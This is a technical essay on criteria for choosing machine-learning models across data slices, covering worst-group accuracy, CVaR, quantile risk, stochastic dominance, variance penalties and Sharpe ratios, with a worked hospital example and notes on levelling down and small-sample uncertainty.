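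Selecting a model by its worst group takes fairly few group labels, since only the validation data need them. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the validation set was cut from 1,199 images to 119, but fell to 76.0% with about 60.

In a wider comparison, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested 50 hyperparameter settings for each of seven training methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, repeating every setting five times. Averaged over the four datasets, selecting models by average instead of worst-group validation accuracy lowered worst-group test accuracy by 10.4 to 24.4 points, depending on the method.

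| Training method | Selected by worst group | Selected by average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Groups cut to equal size | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Ordinary training with the right selection rule beat group DRO with the wrong one by eight points. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for model selection than for training.

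Their results for single datasets support the same conclusion. Ordinary training, with models selected by worst-group accuracy, reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 87.1% and 86.9% for group DRO. Liu and colleagues had found gaps of 19 and 42 points between the two methods. A more thorough search under the same criterion probably explains much of the difference.

These experiments favour worst-group selection by design because they score the result on the same measure and groups that the rule used, so it would be surprising if the rule lost. They do establish the size of the effect on datasets that researchers had picked because the average was known to be misleading.

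### When nobody has labelled the groups

Developers often don't know which examples belong to which group. Yang and colleagues tested substitutes that need only the ordinary class labels, such as "blond" and "not blond". They recorded validation results throughout the training of many models on 12 datasets, and looked up where each rule would have stopped. The table shows how far worst-group test accuracy then fell below that of the best possible stopping point, in percentage points. (The 15-point loss for overall accuracy quoted earlier is the average for six of these datasets.)

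| Stop at | Waterbirds | CelebA | All 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Highest average of the class accuracies | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Smallest standard deviation of the class accuracies | 2.4 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 10.2 |

Selecting models by worst-class accuracy was the best of 14 rules on 10 of the 12 datasets. It gained 7.8 points over selecting by overall accuracy, but selecting by an average that counts every class equally gained 6.8 of those points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from giving rare classes as much weight as common ones, which a defender of averages can accept, and one point comes from concentrating on the single worst class.

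The rule that uses only spread did clearly worse than either. Its largest loss, 29.7 points, came on NICO++, a 60-class task where a model that does badly on every class has a small spread.

Worst-class accuracy works when the neglected group is a large part of its class. If a group makes up 5% of a class and accuracy on it drops from 90% to 50%, accuracy on the class drops by only two points.

Other researchers try to recover the groups themselves. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, start from the observation that a network learns the easy cue first. After one to three passes through the training data, its mistakes should mostly be examples on which that cue misleads. Suppose the cue matches the label in a share ρ of examples, and the network departs from the cue in a share ε. The share of its mistakes that come from minority groups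 is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02 this is 72%, although minority groups are only 5% of the data.

In Liu and colleagues' version of this first step, only about 46% of the misclassified Waterbirds images came from the two minority groups. Most of the rest were waterbirds on water, for which the background is a helpful cue. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network misclassified these because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the data.

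Garg and colleagues split each class into an easy and a hard branch according to these mistakes, then train the network to predict the branch as well as the class. To evaluate a checkpoint, they sort the validation images by predicted branch and take the lowest accuracy of any branch. This inferred worst-group accuracy requires no group labels.

They measured how well it ranks checkpoints with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. Its correlation with true worst-group accuracy was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on a five-class version of Colored MNIST, 0.87 on Waterbirds, 0.71 on photos of skin lesions, and 0.43 on a set of digits in which the digit 8 is rare. On the digits, ordinary training already reached 93.9% accuracy on the worst group, so the network's early mistakes did not identify the 8s.

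The inferred values rank checkpoints better than they estimate true worst-group accuracy. In the second round of splitting on CelebA, the inferred value averaged 70% on validation data, while true worst-group accuracy on the test data was 86%. On Colored MNIST, the inferred value was too high, at 79% against a true 72%. A developer can use such a proxy to choose a checkpoint, but not to tell a hospital how accurate the model will be for its worst-served patients. The correlations also cover only checkpoints of a single model. Two different models would sort the patients into different branches, so their inferred values would be based on different patients.

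Garg and colleagues still used the proxy to choose hyperparameters, with good results. Their method used no group labels at any stage and reached 88.0% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 86.1% in CelebA. Group DRO, which used group labels throughout, had reached 90.7% and 89.3% in earlier papers.

In *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn that several group-inference methods, including some based on a first model's mistakes, either still need some group labels or break down when there are noisy examples or several minorities of different sizes. They instead train a network without labels to divide each image into regions and sort these into recurring concepts, which on Waterbirds included water and bamboo. They then train a classifier on data balanced across these concepts. Such concepts could also serve as slices for selection,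 and because they don't depend on a classifier's mistakes, they would be the same for every candidate model.

### A level that most domains will meet

In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) propose that a model should do well on new domains with high probability. They reject optimizing for the average, because a model with a good average can do badly in many domains, and for the worst case, because that sacrifices performance to guard against something unlikely.

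They assume that source and target domains are random draws from one population, so that a model's risk in a new domain is a random number. Quantile risk minimisation chooses the model with the smallest t such that

probability that the risk in a new domain is at most t ≥ α.

The developer chooses a higher α to be more cautious. At α = 0.5 the criterion is the median risk, and at α = 1 it is the worst case. At α = 0.9 the developer compares models by the error rate each would stay within at nine out of ten hospitals. In finance this quantile is called value at risk.

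A high quantile is hard to estimate from a few domains. An estimate based only on the raw scores of five hospitals assigns no probability to a hospital worse than the worst of the five. Eastwood and colleagues therefore replace each observed risk with a small bell curve and add the curves together, which gives the estimated distribution a tail beyond the largest observed risk. Standard formulas set the curves' width in proportion to the spread of the risks.

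That detail changes which hospital model wins. The raw 80% quantile of the error rate, which is the percentile criterion again, is 12% for A, 20% for C and 21% for B, so A wins. Smoothing with one of the standard formulas and raising α to 0.95 gives about 39% for A, 27% for C and 23% for B, so B wins. C's tail is longer than B's mainly because its excellent result at hospital 1 widens all five of its bell curves, so the criterion again penalises a good result even though it is designed to measure bad ones.

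Eastwood and colleagues regard this behaviour as useful. They prove that as α approaches 1 their method favours models with equal risk in every domain, and that under further conditions it recovers the causal predictor. The case for choosing B therefore rests on the same extrapolation argument as V-REx. They acknowledge that estimating a quantile precisely takes many domains. Their method beat leading alternatives on data from WILDS and DomainBed, but those experiments used the quantile to train models rather than to choose among finished ones.

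### Comparing whole distributions

Each of these rules depends on a setting that someone has to choose. *Beyond Expectations*, a 2024 paper on learning with stochastic dominance, argues that when people combine a mean with a measure of risk, they usually choose the measure and its weight ad hoc. Stochastic dominance avoids this choice by requiring one model to be better than the other under every reasonable setting.

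One model has first-order dominance over another if its score is at least as high at every percentile. Sorted from worst to best, C's scores are 78, 80, 82, 84 and 96, and B's are 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, so C dominates B. Anyone who prefers higher scores should choose C.

Second-order dominance is easier to satisfy. It requires a model's CVaR to be at least as high as the other model's for every fraction, from the worst slice alone up to the overall average. Suppose one model scores 70 and 90 on two slices, and another scores 79 and 83. Neither has first-order dominance, because the first model has the better best slice (90 against 83) and the second has the better worst slice (79 against 70). The second model also has the better average (81 against 80), so it has second-order dominance. Everyone who prefers higher scores and dislikes risk should choose it.

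*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) lists which common criteria respect this ordering. The mean minus the standard deviation does not, since it ranks B above C even though C dominates B. The mean minus the average shortfall below the mean respects it, giving B 79.4 and C 81.6. CVaR respects it for every fraction by definition.

However, dominance often leaves two models unranked. A has a higher average than C but a lower score on its worst slice, so neither dominates. To rank models anyway, Nitsure and colleagues measure how far each pair is from dominance. They plot each model's running total of scores from the worst upwards and square the gap between the two curves. A model's violation ratio is the share of the total squared gap that comes from where its curve is lower. They average this ratio over all of the model's rivals and rank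 the model with the lowest average first.

They applied the method to language models, using individual answers in place of slices. They scored the models' answers to about 5,000 instructions by combining eight automatic measures into one score. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate, a common measure of how often a model beats the others, but close to last by dominance, because its worst answers were so poor.

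For the hospital models, the violation ratios are 0.26 for A, 0.31 for C and 0.94 for B. A ranks first even though it has by far the worst slice, because its running total falls behind only at the bottom and finishes well ahead. Every risk-averse person can accept full second-order dominance, but not all of them can accept the relaxed ranking. A hospital group that wanted to protect its worst site would be wrong to rely on it.

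### One slice can decide everything

Suppose a sixth hospital has scrambled its labels, so every model scores about 50% there. A worst-slice rule would choose whichever model happened to get 51%, regardless of how the models score at the other five hospitals. A hospital with very hard cases would have a similar effect.

Comparing models on the same slice helps show whether label errors explain a low score. If 30% of hospital 5's labels were wrong at random, a model that was truly 90% accurate there would score 66%, which is A's score. But no model could then be expected to score above 70%, and B and C both score 78%, so label errors can't fully explain A's failure.

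One fix is to subtract each score from the best score that any candidate achieved on that slice, then choose the model whose largest gap is smallest. The largest gaps are 12 points for A, 14 for B and 8 for C, so this rule selects C. All the candidates have gaps close to zero on the scrambled hospital, so that slice no longer affects the choice. However, a weakness that all the candidates share does not show up in the gaps, because the baseline is the best candidate's score.

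The problem is worse when the unit is a single example, because the worst examples are often just difficult ones. This may explain why CVaR DRO did poorly in Liu and colleagues' experiments. On Waterbirds, the worst group made up 1% to 10% of the examples that CVaR DRO emphasised at any time, compared with 19% of those that Just Train Twice repeated.

A slice can also be too small for its results alone to determine the choice of model. Suppose hospital 5 treats 10 of every 1,000 patients and the other four hospitals treat equal shares of the rest. Replacing A with C would prevent about one error at hospital 5 and cause about 54 more elsewhere. Someone who counts every patient's error equally should keep A, but someone who thinks no site should run a service that is wrong a third of the time might still replace it, or keep A elsewhere and use another model at hospital 5. This disagreement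 is about whether gains to some patients can make up for losses to others, so more data would not settle it.

High worst-group accuracy can also hide low worst-case precision, and Yang and colleagues found that the two tend to occur together. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. Suppose a model screens 50 ill patients and 1,000 healthy ones. If it detects 30 of the ill and raises 10 false alarms, its worst-class accuracy is 60% and its precision is 75%. If it detects 45 and raises 100 false alarms, its worst-class accuracy rises to 90%, but its precision falls to 31%. Yang and colleagues consider this combination especially worrying in medical diagnosis.

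### The next worst slice may be a new one

A developer can only protect slices that someone has thought to define. Liu and colleagues point out that building even a small labelled validation set requires knowing which misleading cues to look for. Groups defined by background, for example, would not reveal a model's dependence on a particular camera.

The guarantee from worst-group accuracy covers new mixtures of known groups but not new groups. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, three datasets had test data with attributes that were missing from training, such as unfamiliar backgrounds. Rebalancing the training data by group or class had helped a great deal against misleading cues, but it did not improve results on these datasets. Stopping training by worst-class accuracy still lost less than stopping by overall accuracy, but only by 0.2, 1.8 and 2.9 points. The validation data for one of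 the three datasets also included the new combinations.

The worst known score is still informative if the new hospital comes from the same population as the old ones. If the model was trained on none of the five known hospitals and the sixth is another random draw, each of the six is equally likely to have the lowest score. The new hospital therefore has a one in six chance of scoring below all five known ones. With 19 known hospitals, the chance would be one in 20. Choosing the model for its high minimum inflates that minimum, so the real chance is somewhat higher. The worst of five scores is thus closer to a level that five in six hospitals would meet than to a true worst case.

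## Where the criteria agree and where they choose differently

A developer who knows what share of patients each hospital will send can select by the weighted average, and one who knows nothing about the future shares can select by the worst slice. Most developers expect the shares to change within some limit, so they could rate each model by its lowest average under any change within that limit. With one convenient measure of how far the shares have moved, this lowest average equals the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Penalising variability is then the same as preparing for unfavourable shares, but only while the penalty is small. For the three hospital models, the two rules stop being equivalent before the penalty is large enough for B to overtake C.

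### The lowest average after reweighting

Take K slices with scores s₁, s₂, …, whose mean is m and whose standard deviation is σ. Suppose the slices' future shares are q₁, q₂, …, which add up to 1. The chi-square distance between these shares and equal ones is

D = K × [(q₁ − 1/K)² + (q₂ − 1/K)² + …].

With five hospitals, D is 0 if they have equal shares of the patients, 0.25 if hospital 5 has 40% and the others have 15% each, and 4 if one hospital has all the patients. A chi-square ball is the set of all shares for which D is at most a chosen limit, λ². Three steps give the lowest average in the ball.

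1. Write each share as 1/K + vₖ. The vₖ add up to zero, so the new average is m + v₁(s₁ − m) + v₂(s₂ − m) + …
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum after m cannot be lower than −√(v₁² + v₂² + …) × √((s₁ − m)² + (s₂ − m)² + …). Inside the ball the first root is at most λ/√K, and the second equals σ√K, so the sum cannot fall below −λσ.
3. The sum equals −λσ when each vₖ is proportional to m − sₖ, which gives the shares qₖ = (1/K) × [1 − λ(sₖ − m)/σ].

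The lowest average is therefore m − λσ. With λ = 0.5, the least favourable shares for model A are 12%, 14%, 16%, 18% and 40%, and its average falls from 86 to 80.9. With the same λ, the least favourable shares for model C give almost no weight to hospital 1, where C does best, and its average falls from 84 to 80.8. Each model is rated on its own least favourable shares, so the two lowered averages describe different sets of patients.

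*Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) gives this derivation for domains, using losses instead of accuracies. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) gives it for individual training examples. Duchi and Namkoong wanted an objective that was easier to minimise in training. A penalty on the standard deviation of the losses can have several local minima, whereas the worst reweighted loss is convex whenever the loss itself is.

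The formula in step 3 can produce a negative share, and no hospital can send a negative number of patients. The share of the best slice reaches zero first, at

λ = σ / (best score − m).

This limit is 1.27 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.53 for C. C has the lowest limit because one excellent slice accounts for most of its spread.

The limit seldom matters with individual examples. It is λ = 2 for a model that classifies 80% of examples correctly. Duchi and Namkoong set λ to √(2ρ/n), where n is the number of examples and ρ depends on the confidence they want. With ρ = 3 and 1,000 examples, λ is only 0.08. They also prove that λσ overstates the true fall in the average by at most λ² times the range of the losses, which is 0.6 percentage points here. With five hospitals and λ = 1, this bound equals the entire range of the scores, so it guarantees nothing.

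### Three ranges of lambda

The table compares m − λσ with the lowest average that nonnegative shares allow.

| λ | m − λσ: A | B | C | Lowest average: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 80 | 84 | 86 | 80 | 84 |
| 0.6 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| 1 | 75.8 | 78.6 | 77.7 | 75.8 | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| 2 | 65.6 | 77.2 | 71.4 | 66 | 78 | 78 |

Under m − λσ, A wins when λ is below 0.52, C wins from 0.52 to 0.81, and B wins above 0.81. C overtakes A just below C's limit of 0.53, so a developer can interpret that switch as a precaution against a bad mixture of the five hospitals. The switch from C to B can't be interpreted that way, because above C's limit the formula gives hospital 1 a negative share in C's score. At λ = 1 that share is −18%, so C's 96% at hospital 1 lowers its score. If shares must be nonnegative, C stays ahead of B until λ reaches 2, where only the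 worst hospital counts and the two tie.

Followers of Krueger and colleagues would defend the negative share as extrapolation beyond the known hospitals, but they would need evidence about how new hospitals differ from known ones. A developer who wants protection only against changes in the proportions of known hospitals has no reason to choose B.

Xie and colleagues prefer the standard deviation to V-REx's variance because it makes the size of the penalty easier to interpret. Their training method, Risk Variance Penalization, minimises the mean loss across domains plus λ standard deviations. They suggest λ = 1.96/√K, which makes the result an approximate upper confidence limit for the average loss over the population that the domains came from. With five hospitals, λ is 0.88, just enough to select B, even though C matches or beats B at every hospital. A one-sided 95% limit uses 1.645 in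 place of 1.96, which lowers λ to 0.74 and selects C.

They also describe their penalty as equivalent to the extrapolation objective of Krueger and colleagues, which lets the weights fall to a fixed negative limit. This is exactly true with two domains, but with more than two, the λ that makes the two objectives match depends on the model. For example, if weights can go down to −0.1, the λ that reproduces the worst-case accuracy is 2.9 for A, 2.1 for B and 1.4 for C. A developer who ranks these models with one common λ is therefore applying a different rule from the extrapolation objective.

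In training, the penalty made little difference. With λ = 1.13 on PACS, accuracy on the worst of the four domains, averaged over the choice of hidden domain, was 87.0%, compared with 86.2% for ordinary training and 86.7% for group DRO, which minimises the worst domain's loss. On VLCS the figures were 73.1%, 72.9% and 72.6%, in the same order. The standard deviation between repeated runs was usually more than one point. Xie and colleagues took each run's best result on the test data, so these figures are optimistic for all three methods.

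### When a better score counts against a model

A criterion is monotone if raising a model's score on one slice, with the others unchanged, never lowers its overall rating. Any criterion that rates a model by the lowest of its weighted average scores, over a fixed set of nonnegative weightings, is monotone because raising a score cannot lower any of those averages. The mean, the worst-slice score and CVaR (the average over a fixed fraction of the slices, those with the lowest scores) are all criteria of this type.

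The mean minus λ standard deviations is monotone only up to the limit on λ. An extra point on slice k changes m − λσ by (1/K) × [1 − λ(sₖ − m)/σ], which is that slice's share in the least favourable mixture. If that share is negative, improving the slice lowers the rating. At λ = 1, a developer could move C ahead of B by reducing C's accuracy at hospital 1 from 96% to 84%, which would raise C's rating from 77.7 to 79.3.

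Subtracting a multiple of the variance itself causes the same problem. Once the multiplier exceeds 0.042 per point, further improvement at hospital 1 lowers C's rating, and B overtakes C at 0.105.

Investment researchers have long known that the Sharpe ratio is not monotone either. *The Hansen ratio in mean–variance portfolio theory* (2020) gives a simple example for the Hansen ratio, a close relative of the Sharpe ratio that divides the mean by the root mean square. An investment returns −1% with probability 1/6, 1% with probability 1/2 and 2% with probability 1/3. Raising the best return from 2% to 11% quadruples the mean but multiplies the standard deviation by five, so the Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0.8. The Hansen ratio falls too, and *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) confirms that the two ratios have the same best portfolio. Even a very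 rare bonus can lower the Sharpe ratio. In an example from *Safety Third* (2015), a one-in-10,000 chance of an extra 25% return lowers it by about half a percent.

One repair is the monotone Sharpe ratio, which *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (Zhitlukhin, 2018) defines as the highest Sharpe ratio an investment can reach after discarding any part of its return. For instance, if returns follow a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1, discarding the part of any return above 1 raises the ratio from 1 to 1.03. Investors gain nothing by actually discarding returns, so the measure assigns the investment its highest attainable ratio without requiring them to do so.

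With a reference level of 80, C's ratio is highest when its 96% counts as 86%. This gives C a monotone ratio of 0.71, up from 0.63, while A stays at 0.59 and B at zero. The monotone ratio is also zero for every model with a mean at or below the reference level, so variability can no longer improve a negative ratio. But it cannot rank those models against each other. It also cannot rank models that never fall below the level, because their ratios are all infinite. B and C therefore tie at a level of 70.

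The same treatment works for m − λσ. If a developer may count C's best score as lower than it is, C's highest possible rating at λ = 1 is 79.3. C's lowest average under nonnegative shares is also 79.3, and the two repairs always give the same value.

A simpler precaution is to discard every candidate that another one matches or beats on all slices, but this can keep a candidate that is worse on almost all of them. If B scored 78.1 at hospital 5 instead of 78, C would no longer match it there, so B would not be discarded and would be selected at λ = 1, despite scoring lower than C at the other four hospitals.

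None of this contradicts Liu and Vicente's theorem that no other model beats a Sharpe-optimal one on both return and risk. B has the highest Sharpe ratio at a reference level of 70, and C doesn't beat it on both because C has a higher mean but also a larger standard deviation. The theorem covers only these two measures, and a model that no other model beats on both can still lose to or tie with another on every slice.

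### The penalty implied by a ratio

Choosing a reference level for the Sharpe ratio also fixes a value of λ. Let r be the reference level and R the highest ratio that any candidate reaches, and suppose that R is positive. Every candidate then satisfies

(m − r)/σ ≤ R, and therefore m − Rσ ≤ r,

with equality only for the candidate that has the highest ratio. That candidate therefore also has the highest value of m − λσ when λ = R.

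With a reference level of 70, R is B's ratio of 7.07. Setting λ to 7.07 gives ratings of 70 for B, 39 for C and 14 for A. C scores at least 78% at every hospital, yet the ratio ranks it as if it were a model that reliably scores 39%. With a reference level of 80, R is C's ratio of 0.63, which is in the range of λ where C wins under the penalty. The winner by ratio changes at reference levels of 78.8 and 80.7, which are the ratings the tied models share at λ = 0.81 and λ = 0.52.

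When λ is at least √(K − 1), m − λσ is no higher than the model's worst score. Putting all the weight on one slice gives a chi-square distance of K − 1, so a ball with λ = √(K − 1) contains every mixture of slices. With five slices the threshold is 2, and every reference level below 77.2 implies a larger λ. A Sharpe ratio can therefore be more cautious than selecting by the worst slice, though users often adopt it as a compromise between the average and the worst case.

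The threshold grows slowly with the number of slices, from 1.4 for three slices to 4 for 17. In one PACS experiment, Xie and colleagues trained on three domains with λ = 10, which goes far beyond worst-case training.

Robust investing leads to the same formula. *Robust Portfolio Selection Problems* (Ghahtarani, Saif and Ghasemi, 2021) reviews models in which the investor knows how much money is in each asset but is unsure of the expected returns. If those returns can lie anywhere in an ellipsoid whose shape matches the assets' covariances, the portfolio's worst expected return is its estimated mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation. Here the weights are known and the scores are uncertain, whereas in the hospital problem the scores are known and the weights are uncertain. Weights can also be negative in finance, because an investor can sell a borrowed asset.

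### CVaR and exponential tilting on the same scale

CVaR limits each slice's weight instead of the total distance from equal weights. For example, if it averages the worst 40% of five slices, no slice can have more than half the weight. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) describes this as deleting the most favourable part of the data and averaging what remains.

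When the worst fraction f is a whole number of slices, the CVaR weights have a chi-square distance of (1 − f)/f, which corresponds to λ = √((1 − f)/f). With five hospitals, λ is 0.82 for the worst three, 1.22 for the worst two and 2 for the worst one. At the same λ, CVaR is never below m − λσ, because its weights are one of the mixtures in the ball. For C, the mean of the two worst slices is 79, while 84 − 1.22σ is 76.3.

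Chen and colleagues compare this set with two others. In the first, a share ε of future cases can come from anywhere. If those cases are limited to the known slices, the lowest possible average is (1 − ε) times the mean plus ε times the worst score. The second is a total-variation ball, which allows a share ε of cases to move from the best slices to the worst. Moving 20% of patients this way doubles the weight of the worst hospital and removes the best hospital, which lowers the average for both A and C to 80.4.

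Exponential tilting changes all the weights smoothly. Its rating is

−(1/t) × ln[(e^(−t·s₁) + e^(−t·s₂) + …)/K],

where ln is the natural logarithm and t > 0 controls the caution. Each slice's weight is proportional to e^(−t·s), so lower scores get more weight and no weight is ever negative. The rating approaches the mean as t approaches zero and the worst score as t grows. For small t it is close to m − (t/2)σ², so mild tilting behaves like a variance penalty, but it remains monotone where the penalty does not.

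C overtakes A at t = 0.045 per percentage point, where a slice with a score 10 points lower gets about 1.6 times the weight. At that t, hospital 5 has 43% of the weight in A's rating. By the chi-square measure, A's weights are at λ = 0.59 and C's are at 0.24. The same t can therefore correspond to a different λ for each model, because tilting moves the weights further when a model has larger gaps between its slice scores.

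| Criterion | A wins | C wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus λσ | λ below 0.52 | 0.52 to 0.81 | above 0.81 |
| Sharpe ratio | reference level above 80.7 | 78.8 to 80.7 | below 78.8 |
| Lowest average in the chi-square ball | λ below 0.52 | above 0.52 | never |
| CVaR | worst fraction above 50% | below 50% | never |
| Mean mixed with worst score | ε below 14% | above 14% | never |
| Total variation | ε below 20% | above 20% | never |
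| Exponential tilting | t below 0.045 | above 0.045 | never |

All seven criteria select A when the developer is not very cautious and C when the developer is moderately more cautious. They differ only on B, which can win only under the first two. B ties with C when only the worst slice counts. Choosing among the five monotone criteria matters less here than deciding how cautious to be.

### Levelling down

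If a hospital group replaces C with B, the gap between its best and worst hospital shrinks from 18 points to 4, but no hospital gets a better model and four get a worse one. Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that it is common when developers use equality between groups to decide which model to deploy.

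Their explanation is that requiring equality sets the gap between groups but not how well the model performs on either. If a rule requires equal recall (the share of real cases that a model detects) for two groups, the model can satisfy it by detecting 90% of cases in both or 10% in both. Developers usually choose the most accurate model among those that meet the rule. Changing the predictions the model is least sure about in both groups often meets the rule with the least loss of accuracy, and this raises recall in one group and lowers it in the other.

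Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical lung-cancer model that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. A developer can first reclassify some uncertain cases among Black patients as high risk, which detects more cancers but also causes more false alarms. A gap may remain when further false alarms become unacceptable. The developer can still close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, but that leaves more cancers undetected and helps no Black patient.

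They found the less extreme pattern in standard examples from two fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, where the gap closed partly because results for the better-served group got worse. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in recall by lowering average recall for every group. Reports that give only the gap don't show these losses, so a developer who penalises spread should also publish the score of every slice.

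Equal losses alone don't ensure that a model has learned to use the right features. Xie and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour is a misleading cue, to have equal losses in two domains at whatever level they set. The resulting models ignored the digits' shapes and relied on colour.

Strict egalitarians would still prefer B, because they hold that inequality is bad in itself, even when removing it benefits nobody. The usual objection is that a change cannot be an improvement if it is better for no one. An egalitarian can answer that justice depends partly on how people fare compared with others, so a loss to the best-served hospital can make the situation fairer without benefiting anyone. Most egalitarians are pluralists, who also value how well people do in absolute terms. A pluralist can accept that B is better than C in one respect and still choose C. The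 formula m − λσ expresses this trade-off, and a pluralist using it would choose B only if they valued equality enough to set λ above 0.81.

Equality can also matter for its effects. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention that inequality can cause stigma, envy and conflict between groups. Equality might also matter when hospitals compete for a scarce resource. If a region has a fixed number of follow-up scans, a model that detects more cancers at hospital 1 might leave fewer scans for patients elsewhere. C's 96% would then harm other hospitals, and the slice scores alone would no longer measure how well each hospital fares. Where better diagnosis at one hospital doesn't reduce care at the others, the fairness case for B is weak.

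If the developer chooses C over A, three hospitals lose 8 points each but hospital 5 gains 12, so the choice is not levelling down. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off can justify that exchange without valuing equality in itself. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting minimum rates for every group instead of requiring equal rates. With a minimum accuracy of 75%, the developer would rule out A and then choose C over B because C has the higher average.

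## Whether variability can be measured on a few slices

The comparisons so far treat slice scores as exact, but each hospital's score comes from a limited number of patients. Suppose model B is truly 80% accurate at every hospital and the developer tests it on 200 examples from each. As calculated earlier, chance alone then gives the measured scores a standard deviation of 2.8 points, twice the 1.4-point spread that made B look stable.

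An estimate of how much scores vary across slices is uncertain when there are few slices, even if every score is exact. Having few examples per slice also makes each score noisy. If the slices are five hospitals, testing more patients at each one reduces the noise in the scores but not the uncertainty from having only five hospitals.

### Subtracting the noise

A measured score is the model's true accuracy on the slice plus a sampling error. The errors average zero and are unrelated to each other, so the two variances add:

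expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

The sampling variance on a slice with n examples and accuracy p is p(1 − p)/n. The equation holds exactly when the observed variance divides by K − 1, so the figures below do that. To estimate the true variance, a developer subtracts the average sampling variance from the observed variance. With 200 examples per hospital, the results in squared percentage points are:

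| Model | Observed variance | Average sampling variance | Difference | Corrected standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 5.5 | 124.5 | 11.2 |
| B | 2.5 | 8.0 | −5.5 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 6.5 | 43.5 | 6.6 |

The correction hardly changes A or C, whose differences between hospitals are much larger than the noise. For B, it gives a negative variance, which is usually set to zero because a variance can't be negative. B's Sharpe ratio at a reference level of 70 is then 10 divided by zero, which is undefined.

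B's scores are closer together than chance alone would usually produce. If B were exactly 80% accurate at every hospital, its five scores would be this close or closer only about 13% of the time. Assuming differences between hospitals are normally distributed, the scores are also compatible at the 95% level with a true standard deviation of up to about 2.5 points, so B's true ratio could be 4 or any higher number. The ratio is least reliable for the model that scores best on it, because a small error in a small denominator changes the result a lot.

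Subtracting a penalty is much less sensitive to the spread. With λ = 1, B's rating is 80 if its true spread is zero and 77.5 if it is 2.5. That range is finite, but it still matters because C's corrected rating is 77.4. The correction removes noise that had made B look less even than it may be, so it doesn't count against B.

### Five hospitals are a small sample

Suppose the developer tests C on so many patients that its five scores are exact. The standard deviation of those scores, calculated with K − 1 in the denominator, is 7.1 points. If accuracies in the wider population of hospitals follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 4.2 to 20.3 points. With 20 hospitals, the interval would run from 24% below the estimate to 46% above it, and with 50 hospitals from 17% below to 25% above. De Jong and colleagues warn about estimating spread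 from fewer than ten hospitals, but these intervals suggest that even ten may be too few.

One response is shrinkage, which pulls an uncertain estimate towards a more stable value. Paulsen and Söhl (2017), in *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion*, mention shrinking estimated returns as one way for investors to limit estimation error. A developer can shrink variance estimates in the same way, assuming that candidates for one task probably vary by broadly similar amounts.

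The three corrected variances average 54. Moving each model's variance halfway to that average gives standard deviations of 9.5 for A, 4.9 for B and 7.0 for C. At a reference level of 70, B's Sharpe ratio falls from 6.3 to 2.03, while C's is 2.00 and A's is 1.69. B's threefold lead over C has almost disappeared. If the developer sets B's negative variance to zero before taking the average, C leads B by 1.99 to 1.89. The choice between B and C therefore depends on a minor detail of the calculation, which suggests that five scores provide little information about which to choose. Moving halfway is also a judgement. With more candidates, a developer could use the spread of their variances to estimate how far to shrink them.

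### The standard error of a ratio

Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived formulas for the uncertainty of a Sharpe ratio when there are many observations. For independent, normally distributed scores on K slices, the standard error is about

√[(1 + SR²/2) / K],

where SR is the ratio. The 1 comes from uncertainty about the mean and SR²/2 from uncertainty about the standard deviation. The second term is larger whenever the ratio exceeds 1.4. At B's ratio of 6.3 it makes up 95% of the variance, so nearly all the uncertainty in B's ratio comes from the spread.

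The formula is an approximation for large samples. *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond* (Benhamou, 2018) gives the exact distribution for normal scores, a rescaled version of Student's t. On average, the estimated ratio is 1.08 times the true ratio with 12 observations, 1.25 times with five and 1.77 times with three.

The exact distribution is also much wider in small samples than Lo's formula implies. If the true ratio is 2, estimates from five slices have a standard deviation of 1.46, while the formula gives 0.77. With three slices, the variance is infinite. Even with 12 observations, Benhamou's 95% interval for an estimated ratio of 1 runs from 0.21 to 1.79. With 60 observations, it narrows to between 0.68 and 1.32.

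Both calculations assume that the observations are independent. Hospitals that share a laboratory or a scanner supplier may provide less information than the same number of independent hospitals. Lo found a comparable problem in hedge funds, where correlation between successive monthly returns could cause the annual Sharpe ratio to be overstated by as much as 65%.

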